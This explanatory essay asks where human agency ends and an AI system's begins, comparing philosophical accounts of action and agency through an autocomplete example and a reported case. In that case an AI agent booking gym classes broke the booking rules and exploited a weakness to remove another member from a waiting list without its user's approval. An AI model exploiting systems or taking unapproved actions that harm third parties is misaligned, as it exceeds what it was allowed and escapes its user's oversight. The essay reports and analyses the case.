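# Hybrid agency: where an AI system's agency starts and human agency stops

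## The question and the terms it needs

Hybrid agency is action that a human and a machine produce together and that neither would have produced alone. Agency is the capacity to act, rather than just have things happen in or to you. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and sociologists disagree about what this capacity requires, and therefore about whether a machine can have it. For the same reason, they disagree about the boundary question, which is where the human's part in joint work ends and the machine's begins. Two cases, one invented and one real, illustrate this question.

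### An accepted sentence and a gym booking

A writer working on an essay about her home town types "The town changed slowly, and" and stops to think. Her word processor contains a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text one small piece at a time. The model suggests "nobody noticed until the bakery closed." in grey letters after her cursor. She had no ending in mind, but she reads this one, likes it and presses a key to accept it. The words turn black like the rest of the essay.

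In a real case from Melbourne, Andrew Bird, who works in the AI business, wanted places in gym classes that filled up quickly, so he gave the task to an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model with a goal, tools and some memory that can take a series of steps without a person approving each one. Bird's *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* calls it "a practical little automation". (Mythos is a model from the AI company Anthropic.) SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which republishes a BBC report, dates this to April 2026. Bird was using OpenClaw, software for directing an agent by chat message, with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

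The agent booked Bird into classes months ahead, further than the gym's rules allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for one class, then asked whether it could move him up. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent replied that it had tried removing the person in first place, that the removal had worked, and that Bird was now third. He asked it to put the other member back, but it could not. He then had it write to the booking software's supplier to report the weakness.

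ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster, published the story on 10 August 2026. A day later the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, published a notice describing the removal as something Bird "didn't explicitly approve" (ASD, 2026). The notice summarises the ABC's report, so it doesn't independently confirm it. The published details seem to come from Bird himself. Information Age reports considerable public doubt because his employer sells AI products, and SigmaLive adds that he declined a BBC interview and has deleted his blog post without explaining why. The factual record therefore calls for some caution, but the case works well enough as an illustration because the pattern is common. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), humans set the objective and agents improvised the means in dozens of recent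 breaches.

The accounts differ on what Bird asked, which is the detail that matters most. According to Information Age, he asked *whether* the agent could move him up, while Axios reports that he asked it *to* move him up. "Could you move me up?" can be a question or a polite order, and the removal happened before Bird had said which he meant.

### Four questions that people run together

"Who did it?" sounds like one question about these cases. It is at least four:

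- Edge: where does one agent stop and another begin?
- Share: how much of the result comes from each?
- Ownership: whose act is it?
- Answerability: who has to explain it, repair it or take the blame?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. Two people who write a book together have separate bodies, so the boundary between them is clear, but they may have no idea how much each contributed. A judge who signs a search warrant adds a few seconds of work to a file on which police officers spent months, yet issuing the warrant is still her act. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though the bite was not the owner's act.

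The writer's share of the accepted sentence depends on whether we count words or decisions. She supplied five of the eleven words and the model supplied six, but she made the only decision about what went into the essay. Even the word count does not separate two independent contributions, because a different opening from her would have led the model to a different ending. Neither count determines who is answerable for the sentence. If the essay is a memoir and the bakery never closed, readers will expect the writer to correct it.

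The gym booking is harder, partly because more than two parties contributed to it. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio, quoted in Information Age, called Bird's goal the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the weakness in the booking system the vulnerability. This list does not give the size of each contribution. In his account each looks necessary, since if any one had been missing, the other member would probably have kept their place, and it is not obvious what it would mean to call one necessary condition larger than another.

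Bird says that he did not intend to cancel anyone's spot. The agent's messages are in the first person ("I tested this"), and one of them apologises for carelessness, according to the Romanian news site Digi24, which relays The Guardian's account. This wording is poor evidence for or against the agent's ownership of the act, because a model that has learned from human prose will produce "I" and "sorry" in such places whether or not it can feel sorry. Answerability is a separate matter. Victoria Police saw no apparent offence, and a law professor in the same account considers whoever deployed the agent answerable, but she can hold that view without deciding whose act the removal was.

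Much of the confusion in everyday talk comes from mixing up these questions. Someone who says "The AI did it" may be reporting which part of a text came from a program, making a claim about who acted, or trying to avoid answering for it. Listeners can easily mistake the report for an excuse.

### What makes something an action

To answer the ownership question, we need some account of what an action is. If a man sneezes and knocks over a vase, something has happened to him, but if he throws the vase, he has done something. The movements might look much alike on film, so the difference must lie in something other than the movements.

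In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that", or by naming a mere cause, such as a loud noise that made him jump. Someone who answers "No particular reason" has not rejected the question, because he accepts that it was fair to ask for a reason.

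She added that the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man who pumps poisoned water into a house is moving his arm, working a pump, filling a tank and poisoning the people inside, but if he does not know about the poison, he is intentionally doing only the first three. In the gym booking, a single change to the waiting list moved Bird up and removed another member. Bird can say why he wanted to move up. If asked why he removed the other member, he can only say that, by his own account, he did not know it was happening. By Anscombe's test, he did not intentionally remove anyone. The test does not settle whether the agent did.

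The question "Why?" relies on what Anscombe called practical knowledge. People who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without having to watch themselves to find out. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025) applies this idea to work that an AI tool has produced. In their example, a man sketching a robot lets a program draw the arm. Asked why he shaded it that way, he can only reply that the program rendered it like that. A watercolour painter also gets effects she did not foresee, but she can use her technique to explain why the paint bled. The sketcher has no such explanation, so Zhang and Varshney hold that he has lost some of his practical knowledge of what he is making.

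The writer is in much the same position. She can say that she accepted the ending because it is concrete and suits the tone. But to explain why it mentions the bakery and not the school, she has to study the sentence as any other reader would. That seems right, but the contrast with unaided writing is less clear than the sketcher example suggests. Writers working alone often cannot say why one noun occurred to them rather than another, and nobody concludes that someone else wrote the phrase.

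People who work together can get round gaps of this kind. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the plan, but he can pass the question "Why?" to the captain, who does, and his hauling remains an intentional part of what the crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney take this idea, called "epistemic deferment", from the philosopher Ben Laurence. In their view, the sketcher cannot pass the question to his program in the same way, because the program is not conscious and there is nobody there who knows the answer. A user can type "Why?" into a chat window and receive a fluent paragraph, but the views differ on whether that paragraph gives a reason or only has the form of one.

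In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on must cause the action. A reason, in his account, consists of a pro-attitude, such as a wish, and a belief that the action would serve it. Someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. For example, a man who walks to the kitchen may want coffee and also want to escape a dull conversation. Either wish would justify the walk, but for Davidson, the one he acted on is the one that caused him to go.

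Davidson himself saw a difficulty with this. In a later essay he imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The climber knows that he could get rid of it by loosening his grip, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack. His wish and his belief have caused what he wanted, but he has not let go on purpose. For him to have done so, they would have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is. The gym case raises the same problem. Bird's wish to move up the list helped cause his moving up, but it did so through a program that selected a means he had not considered. Calling the removal his act implies that his wish caused it in the right way.

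A machine would also have to meet different requirements under the two accounts. On Davidson's, it would need something that functions as wishes and beliefs. Somebody might hope to find that in a program, although Davidson set demanding conditions for having beliefs. On Anscombe's, it would need to know what it is doing without observing itself, which looks harder to establish from the text a program produces.

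### How a language model becomes an AI agent

The machines in the two examples are more alike than they may seem. A language model takes a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the end and runs the computation again on the longer text. This process produced the ending about the bakery. It stopped after the last word, and nothing more would have happened if the writer had looked away.

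To build an agent, developers place the same kind of model inside an ordinary program, which engineers call a harness. It adds three things:

- Tools. The developers give the model a list of commands, such as searching the web or sending a message. When the model's output contains one of these commands in the right form, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.
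- Memory. The model by itself keeps no record from one run to the next. The harness stores the goal, the steps so far and what came of them, and feeds the relevant parts back in.
- Planning. Before the first command the model writes out the steps that might lead to the goal, and it rewrites them as results come in.

The harness repeats this cycle until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches some limit. A person sets the goal at the start and may see nothing more until the end. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, distinguishes on this basis between chatbots, which respond when someone types something, and agents, which can carry on with a task, often unsupervised. In the gym case, the cycle led from a question about a waiting list to a command sent to the booking system, and Bird read about it afterwards.

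This construction also makes it harder to say where agency begins on the machine's side. Anthropic trained the model, Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, and Bird connected it to his accounts and gave it the errand. Steinberger told Information Age that any harness could have produced the episode, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually reject such behaviour. Both remarks suggest that the behaviour came from the model rather than the harness, but the model could not have removed anyone without a harness.

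The term "AI agent" comes from engineering and does not settle whether such a system has agency. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Tuquero quotes, compares agents that break into computer systems to a chess program that beats him: "it's just a program pursuing its objectives". He means to counter the idea of a machine with a mind of its own. But a philosopher who thinks agency consists in pursuing objectives could accept Russell's description and conclude that the program has agency.

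### The blind man's stick

A well-known version of the puzzle about where an agent begins and ends predates these AI systems. Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who helped bring ideas about feedback and control into the study of mind, described it in essays he collected in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). A blind man taps his way along a street with a stick. Does he begin at the hand that holds the stick, at the tip that touches the pavement, or somewhere halfway along?

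Bateson thought it was nonsense to ask whether a blind man's mind ends at his skin or somewhere along his stick. Where to draw the line depends on what one is trying to explain. The stick is a path along which differences travel: the kerb changes the tap, the tap changes the pressure on the man's hand, he changes his step, and the next tap comes from a new place. Explaining how he walks requires the whole loop of street, stick and man, and a line drawn anywhere across it would cut out part of the explanation. When he sits down to eat lunch, the stick no longer matters, and the line can go back to his skin.

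The writer and her model also form a loop of this kind, since she types, reads the output and types again in response. But the man in Bateson's case uses his stick to feel the pavement, not to decide where to go. The only open question in his case is where the boundary lies. Everyone agrees that he is the one walking and that he should apologise if his stick hits someone. In the gym booking, all four questions are open at once.

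The answers differ on how many agents there are and where they are. On the strictest view, only the human acts, because a machine fails the enactive account's three conditions: an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, have norms of its own and be the source of its interactions with the world. Others hold that agency requires less, and that the machine is a second agent alongside the person. Defenders of extended agency count one agent, the human, whose thinking and acting happen partly through the machine, as the blind man's walking happens through his stick. Another view also counts one agent, but takes it to be the person and machine together, a group that acts on its own aims much as a committee or firm does. Relational accounts deny that the two were ever separate things, and hold that the line between them is drawn by particular practices for particular purposes. The last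 position builds on Donna Haraway's claim that nothing makes itself. The writer and the model both owe what they can do to countless others, so neither brings to the sentence an agency that was ever purely its own.

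## The view that only the human acts

On the strictest view, Bird's AI agent did nothing, so it did not remove anyone from the waiting list. A program ran and a name disappeared, but only the people who built the program, connected it to the booking system or gave it the errand acted. Similarly, the ending about the bakery appeared after the writer's cursor, but only she did anything with it.

Two different arguments lead to this view. The first is that a machine is a tool, with no purposes except those its makers and users give it. The second is that living things have to keep themselves alive, and nothing in a machine corresponds to this.

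### Borrowed purposes

A shopping list with the word "milk" on it is about milk, but only because people write and read such lists. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". It is broader than intending to do something, since a memory or a fear is also about something. The philosophers John Searle and John Haugeland distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of minds from the derived intentionality of signs and artefacts. The list's intentionality is derived, whereas a person's thought of milk is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it.

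In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) place language models a step further from human meaning. The texts in the training data have derived intentionality because people wrote them to mean something. A model's output gets its meaning from those texts, and feeding that output back in as input adds another layer of derivation. On this account, the suggested ending is about a bakery because many people have written about bakeries. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats a model's apparent grasp of meaning as inherited from human authors.

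So far this is an argument about meaning. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), extends it to action. She takes from the philosophy of action five conditions that behaviour has to meet before we can judge it morally as an action:

- The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
- The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
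- The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
- The behaviour has an effect.
- The effect reaches someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions without much difficulty. In the gym case, internal states of the program caused it to send a command, the command changed the list, and another member lost a place. In her view, computers lack mental states, above all the intending to act. Suppose John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. Johnson argues that John, unlike Jack, freely formed an intending to act. Her account therefore requires more than Davidson's wish and belief, since Jack has those too.

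Some computer systems are unpredictable even to their programmers. Johnson argues that this does not establish that they are free, because we cannot know whether their unpredictability resembles ours in the way that matters morally, a way she admits is mysterious. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a similar point about language models, which pick each piece of text partly at random. This randomness does not amount to choice, Keshet argues, because the model neither owns its outputs as commitments nor produces them for reasons. That seems right about randomness. If a woman rolls a die to pick a restaurant, she makes the choice, not the die, because she decided to go by the result.

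Johnson concludes that computer systems "can never be" moral agents in their own right, which is more than her argument supports. If we cannot tell whether a machine's freedom is like ours, we cannot be sure that it is different. And if nobody can describe what John has and Jack lacks, it is hard to check whether a machine lacks it.

In the other half of her paper, which doesn't depend on freedom, Johnson denies that computers are neutral objects like stones. A designer builds an artefact to be poised to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, which she counts as a kind of intentionality. A landmine is poised to explode under a certain weight. If a child steps on it years after the war, nobody is nearby and nobody meant to kill that child, but the explosion still depends on what the designer made and where a soldier put it. Johnson says the same about a program that searches the internet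 for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it is doing, but "it learns as it was programmed to learn". Designer, artefact and user act together, and the two humans have taken a risk by starting something they don't fully understand. Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities, which belong in a moral assessment of what happened but are never agents by themselves.

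In both of Johnson's examples, somebody wanted to cause harm. The soldier wanted the mine to kill people, though not this child, and the user of the program wanted it to infect computers. By Bird's account, nobody in the gym case wanted a member to lose a place. The user's purpose there explains why the program was dealing with the waiting list, but not the removal. Johnson could answer that he took a risk, as her users do. That would be a good reason to hold him answerable, but it wouldn't settle whether the removal was his act.

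The idea of borrowed purposes faces a further difficulty. People get many of their purposes from parents, teachers and employers, and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that natural selection is related to human minds much as an engineer is to a machine. If a purpose that came from elsewhere could never become one's own, people would have very few purposes of their own. Defenders of this view therefore need to explain what makes a purpose belong to the system that pursues it. Enactivists, who hold that mind and agency arise from the self-maintaining activity of a living or behaving body, offer an answer.

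### Cells that make themselves

The answer goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for what distinguishes living things. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which in turn keep regenerating the network and make it a distinct unit in space.

A cell illustrates both parts. Chemical reactions inside it produce enzymes, which keep the reactions going, and fatty molecules, which form a membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules close together. If it bursts, they drift apart and the reactions stop, and if the reactions stop, the membrane decays. A car factory also has processes that produce components, but it makes cars rather than itself, and people have to repair it.

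Maturana and Varela were quite willing to call living systems machines. What mattered to them was how the parts were organised, so the definition does not by itself exclude something artificial. (Haraway's later objection is to the "self" in self-production.)

Autopoiesis is a theory of what a living thing is. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde moved from there to what a living thing does by comparing definitions of agency from robotics, biology and philosophy. They found that the definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. From this they drew three conditions for agency, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

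### Three conditions and a bacterium

**Individuality.** A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace only because people find it useful to group them. If an agent were a unit only in this sense, it would need an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, and that observer would need another, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must mark itself off, as a cell does by producing its membrane.

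**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the source of what it does, but it is surprisingly hard to say what this means. It cannot mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and still chooses its course. Nor do statistical measures of who influences whom settle the matter. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for nearly the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for the agent's ability to change the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings:

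$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\; p\in Q$$

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side changes the other. The last runs in only one direction, with the agent's own state changing *p*, one or more of the conditions in *Q*, for a limited time *T*. For example, a diver pushes off a rock with her legs, which changes her condition from standing on solid ground to falling through air. The dive is her action, even though gravity causes the rest of the movement.

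Normativity means that an action can succeed or fail by some standard. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease comes from that person's own body, but it is not an action, because it serves no aim that the person has. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the standard must come from the agent's own organisation, so it isn't enough for an observer to find the behaviour useful.

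They test the conditions on five cases, of which only the bacterium meets all three:

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
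| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium shows how the conditions connect. Its metabolism keeps rebuilding its parts and its membrane, which makes it an individual. Because it has to rebuild itself, sugar is good for it, since it keeps the process going, and poisons are bad for it, since they break the process down. Nobody has to assign these values, because the bacterium would fall apart without the right chemicals. It swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When they turn one way, it moves roughly straight ahead, and when they reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It registers only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. If the concentration has been rising, it tumbles less often, so it tends to end up where there is more sugar. By changing how often it tumbles, it changes its own relation to the water, and the sugar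 it reaches lets it keep rebuilding itself.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organisation that regulates its dealings with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. An organisation is autonomous in this sense if its processes depend on each other and each would run down if cut off from the rest. These processes need not be chemical. Barandiaran and colleagues also mention patterns of brain activity and social habits, and Barandiaran and Almendros apply the idea to a person's habits, which survive by being exercised. A philosopher who struggles to get a paragraph right is following norms that come from being a philosopher, even though her metabolism doesn't depend on the result.

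The definition leaves two problems unresolved, as its authors acknowledge. They cannot yet say how to treat a reflex, which helps an organism but works independently of the rest of it. They also concede that the modeller often chooses whether something counts as a changed condition or as one more variable. The second problem matters because they introduced individuality to avoid relying on an observer. If the modeller has to decide who is modulating whom, interactional asymmetry makes the definition depend on an observer again.

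### Language models under the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to language models. They find that the models completely fail the table's first and third questions and partly fail the one about the source of the interaction.

On individuality, they point out that people build and maintain the model, and that its own activity does not produce it. It is also hard to say what "the system" is. It might be the incoming text, which the software turns into a grid of numbers. It might be the transformer, the design behind most language models, whose blocks of operations transform those numbers. Or it might be the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. One can find the bacterium's boundary by asking which processes keep each other going, but one can't find a boundary around the model in the writer's word processor that way. The model's trained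 values would stay unchanged on a disk if nobody ever ran it again.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that nothing threatens a language model and that its standards come from outside. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next piece of text, measures the error by a standard that people chose, and adjusts the model to reduce that error. Although the model has no purpose of its own, they call its output purpose-structured, because the training texts are full of human purposes, and purpose-bounded, because later training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable.

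They also point out that models can identify their mistakes when asked but do not notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker than it was. The same paper describes newer "reasoning" models, which are trained to write out and evaluate intermediate steps. Such a model may well correct an error before anyone points it out. This does not refute the argument from the source of the standard, because a model that checks its own work may still be using a standard its developers chose.

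Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards, is a harder case. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it partial credit because the evaluation happens within the system's continuing interaction with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues would give it less, since they exclude systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside. Many language models go through reinforcement learning, but their values stay fixed after training. Any normativity the training involved is not obviously still present when the writer presses the key.

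Barandiaran and Almendros are more generous on interactional asymmetry, conceding that the model partly meets this condition, especially when developers add memory, planning and tools. They compare a prompted model to something rolling down a slope, but the model can reshape the slope as it rolls because each piece of output becomes part of the next input. They also compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some agency by leaving himself notes and photographs, although he, unlike the model, has aims for the notes to serve.

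If the model is not acting, we need another word for what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros call it an operation, meaning a sequence of events that an outside observer can interpret as leading to an end. An action, by contrast, gets its purpose from the agent who performs it. A task can be either, depending on whether a machine or a person does it. For example, moving someone up a waiting list is an action when a receptionist does it but only an operation when Bird's program does. Everyday verbs such as "write", "book" and "remove" name tasks, so "the program removed her" can be true without settling whether anyone acted.

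Even if the machine has no agency, it still affects the writer who uses it. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), another enactive paper, argues that because a language model lacks true linguistic agency, people have to do more of the work of sustaining a conversation with it. Barandiaran and Almendros think a model can even intervene while a person is still forming an intention, which they call midtended agency.

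### Whether a different design would pass

Unlike Johnson, most enactivists do not rule out machine agency permanently. Barandiaran and colleagues state that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of "genuine digital agency", although they doubt that systems like today's could ever have a living body. They also suggest that the lack of agency may be a useful safety feature, because a machine that could create its own norms could also revolt.

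*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) goes much further, claiming that some existing systems already qualify. It takes three conditions from Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann's enactive account of language and turns them into engineering requirements. The system must have a body whose state affects what it can perceive and do, take part in language with others, and be precarious, meaning that its continuation depends on what happens. It must meet all three conditions within one continuing history. Ordinary language agents without bodies fail on embodiment and precariousness, while computer models of autopoiesis fail on language.

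The weak point is precariousness. Suppose an engineer gives a robot an energy score and programs it to shut down for good when the score reaches zero. Whether the robot keeps running now depends on its behaviour, but only because the engineer decided that it should. An enactivist can reasonably say that this is one more norm imposed from outside. But the bacterium didn't choose its dependence on sugar either, so a better test is whether the system's own activity keeps its parts in existence. The shutdown rule doesn't help the robot pass this test, since its parts would last just as well without the score. A machine that had to keep rebuilding its own components would be a much stronger candidate for agency.

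The same test helps with AI agents that have lasting memory and work on long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote when such agents performed poorly, and they warned that small errors would accumulate without a person there to correct them. That part of their paper is now dated, and Bird's agent found and exploited a weakness in a booking system while running an errand. But they said at the time that their verdict did not depend on performance. Memory and long tasks strengthen the case for interactional asymmetry, because more of what the agent does next depends on what it has already done. They strengthen the case for individuality much less, because a file of notes doesn't weaken with disuse as a habit does, and a longer task doesn't give the agent a goal of its own.

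An AI system that had to earn the money for its own computing would come closer to counting as an agent. If it failed, it would stop running, so its behaviour would help to sustain it. People would still build the machines, repair them and keep the electricity on, but every organism also relies on things it did not make. An enactivist who wanted to deny that the system is an agent would have to show, by examining that particular system, that its processes do not depend on each other in the right way.

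van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give memory a much larger role. They look for a threshold that humans and higher animals pass and that does not require life or consciousness. In their model, what an agent does always depends on its environment, on its repertoire of possible behaviour and on what they call its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Language models did not pass, in their judgement, but they saw a possible route in combining two existing designs, an agent architecture from 2023 and modules like those of Coscientist, a language-model system for chemistry experiments. On this standard, lasting memory could change the verdict.

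Others doubt that the design can settle the question. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) considers the three enactive conditions and asks whether agency is a real characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that what matters is a standing people confer when they keep track of who has committed to what. On this view, a machine could have every capacity anyone has proposed for agency and still lack that standing. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this kind of view because they think social convention cannot decide what a system is. Their objection seems fair for ownership but less so for answerability, where we decide some things by convention, such as the age at which a child can sign a contract.

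### Why anything has to be at stake

The enactive account has the odd result that a bacterium is an agent and a language model is not. Anscombe's question "Why?" makes no sense when put to a bacterium, whereas a language model can work out that someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella. Many philosophers would reverse the classification. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. This raises the question of why keeping oneself going should matter more to agency than being sensitive to reasons.

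Enactivists reply that a reason has to be a reason *for* someone. The philosopher Hans Jonas, on whom Barandiaran and colleagues draw, argued that an organism has to keep doing something to exist. It therefore has something to lose, and things can go well or badly for it. Russell's chess program pursues an objective, but only the players care about winning. If the program loses every game, nothing has gone wrong for it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* similarly argues that a model does not understand a reward signal as a reason and cannot consider whether to accept it. People use the model within their practices of giving reasons, but the model does not take part in them.

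Barandiaran and colleagues can add that they are defining only minimal agency. Giving and weighing reasons is a more complex form, so a bacterium's inability to do it counts against their definition no more than its lack of language does. They also think a system's organisation is better evidence of agency than its behaviour alone. This caution is sensible with language models, whose stated reasons are no better as evidence than the gym agent's apology.

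These replies make a good case that an agent needs something at stake, but a weaker case that the stake must be the agent's own continuation. A hunger striker acts on a reason and damages her body in doing so. Enactivists can answer that she is maintaining her identity as someone with certain commitments, and Barandiaran and Almendros' account of habits allows for this. But if self-maintenance includes keeping up a commitment, it is no longer obvious that only living things can maintain themselves. A machine whose dispositions survived only through its own activity might qualify, even without a metabolism. Present language models probably don't, since using them leaves their trained values unchanged, but that is because of how engineers currently build them.

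Whether the bacterium is an agent is also disputed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but do not think this makes them agents, because such an organism's response to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables is different, because its behaviour depends partly on that cat's own history. An AI agent would pass their test only if its own history shaped its goals and behaviour in a similar way, whether or not it had anything to lose.

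## The view that the machine is an agent of its own

If an agent can have nothing to lose, Bird's program may well have acted when it removed the other gym member. In that case the booking involved two agents, and we can ask where one's agency stopped and the other's began, as we would with two people sharing an errand.

Most defenders of this view are functionalists, who define a capacity by what it does rather than by what it is made of. Anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. For them, a missing body matters less than enactivists think. A language model that cannot see the rain can still read the forecast, as a person indoors might. It can also close a car's sunroof by sending a signal, without needing a hand. Barandiaran and Almendros offer both replies on the functionalists' behalf, although they reject the conclusion.

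### Agency by degrees

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes two approaches that the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes. On the standard view, an agent needs mental states that cause what it does, as in Johnson's five conditions. The non-standard view drops this requirement and places systems on a spectrum. Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave it three criteria:

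- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to the next.

A letterbox is interactive, since people put letters in and take them out, but it does nothing between visits. A chess program that keeps calculating during its opponent's turn is autonomous in the undemanding sense that it acts between interactions, and if losing changes how it plays, it is adaptable too.

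Floridi and Sanders added that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to track. Someone who watches only the games sees a player whose style changes, while a programmer reading the code may see one fixed rule for adjusting numbers. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, tried to define agency without reference to an observer.

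Other lists are longer. The philosopher Leonard Dung lists five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the world directly), planning and intentionality, which here means acting for reasons. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel keep autonomy and efficacy, and add goal complexity and generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. They use these four dimensions to profile each system, because systems with different profiles need different oversight. For example, a self-driving car and a chat assistant might be equally independent of human control, but only the car can hit a pedestrian.

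Dung's dimensions give quite different profiles for the two cases from the start:

| Dimension | Bird's AI agent | The model in the word processor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Fairly high: it served Bird's wish by a means he had not named | Low: it continued a text |
| Autonomy | High within the errand, which Bird had set | Very low: it stopped after one suggestion |
| Efficacy | High: it changed a stranger's place on a real list | Very low: the essay stayed the same until the writer pressed a key |
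| Planning | Unclear: the reports describe only a few steps | At most a few words ahead |
| Intentionality | Disputed | Disputed |

How autonomous the program was depends on what Bird said to it, and news reports disagree about that. If he told it to move him up, it chose only how to do so. If he only asked whether it could, it also treated his question as an instruction, and more of what followed originated with the program.

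The entry for goal-directedness is also less certain than it looks. A system that pursues a goal should find another route when the obvious one is closed. The psychologist William James illustrated this by contrasting iron filings, which press uselessly against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who will climb a wall to reach Juliet. The published accounts of the gym case describe an attempt that worked, so they don't show what the program would have done if that attempt had failed. Someone could find out by running the same errand many times on a mock booking system. Adding an instruction that nobody else should lose a place would also help test for intentionality. If the program then left the list alone, its behaviour would be sensitive to a reason. Many functionalists would ask for little more, but Anscombe would still ask whether the program knew what it was doing.

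People who drop the requirement that agents be biological disagree about whether agency comes in degrees. The philosophers Symons and Abumusab recommend studying agency by dimensions because strict thresholds get in the way of understanding how language models already affect social life. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that human agency is the wrong threshold but think we need one. They argue on practical grounds that we rely on machines but trust people, and that a system with only some agent-like qualities still needs fail-safes. This is a good argument for setting a threshold somewhere, but it doesn't show that agency itself is all-or-nothing.

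A bigger limitation, for the boundary question, is that these criteria don't measure how much each agent contributed. Two surgeons who operate together may both have as much agency as anyone can, regardless of which of them did most of the operation. Similarly, a high score for the program would not reduce Bird's part. Fourie adds that a profile doesn't determine what *type* of agent a system is. Legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, needs no particular inner motive, so a machine might conceivably have it without being a moral agent.

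### Agency without intelligence

Floridi calls systems such as ChatGPT "agency without intelligence". A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing what dirt is, and Floridi thinks AI engineers have similarly built systems that can succeed at a much wider range of tasks without needing to understand them. As Barandiaran and Almendros reconstruct his position, agency consists of capability, the power to perform certain actions, and autonomy, the power to perform them without outside control.

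They reply that this is too broad, since a system's output does not become an action just because the system produced it. They also think Floridi's phrase should be reversed, and prefer "(collective) intelligence without agency". In their view, the intelligence belongs to the people whose writing went into the model. They estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from the equivalent of two million books, about as much as 4,000 people read in their lifetimes. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and object that Floridi's phrase misplaces human agency and responsibility.

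This dispute is partly about words. Floridi uses "autonomy" to mean freedom from outside direction, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros require a system to produce its own norms, so each side could accept the other's account of what Bird's program did and still disagree about calling it agency. But the two phrases emphasize different things. A talking library seems the better picture of the accepted sentence, since the ending about the bakery draws on what many people have written and had no effect until the writer accepted it. The picture fits the gym booking less well, because that involved taking people off a waiting list, which a library does not do.

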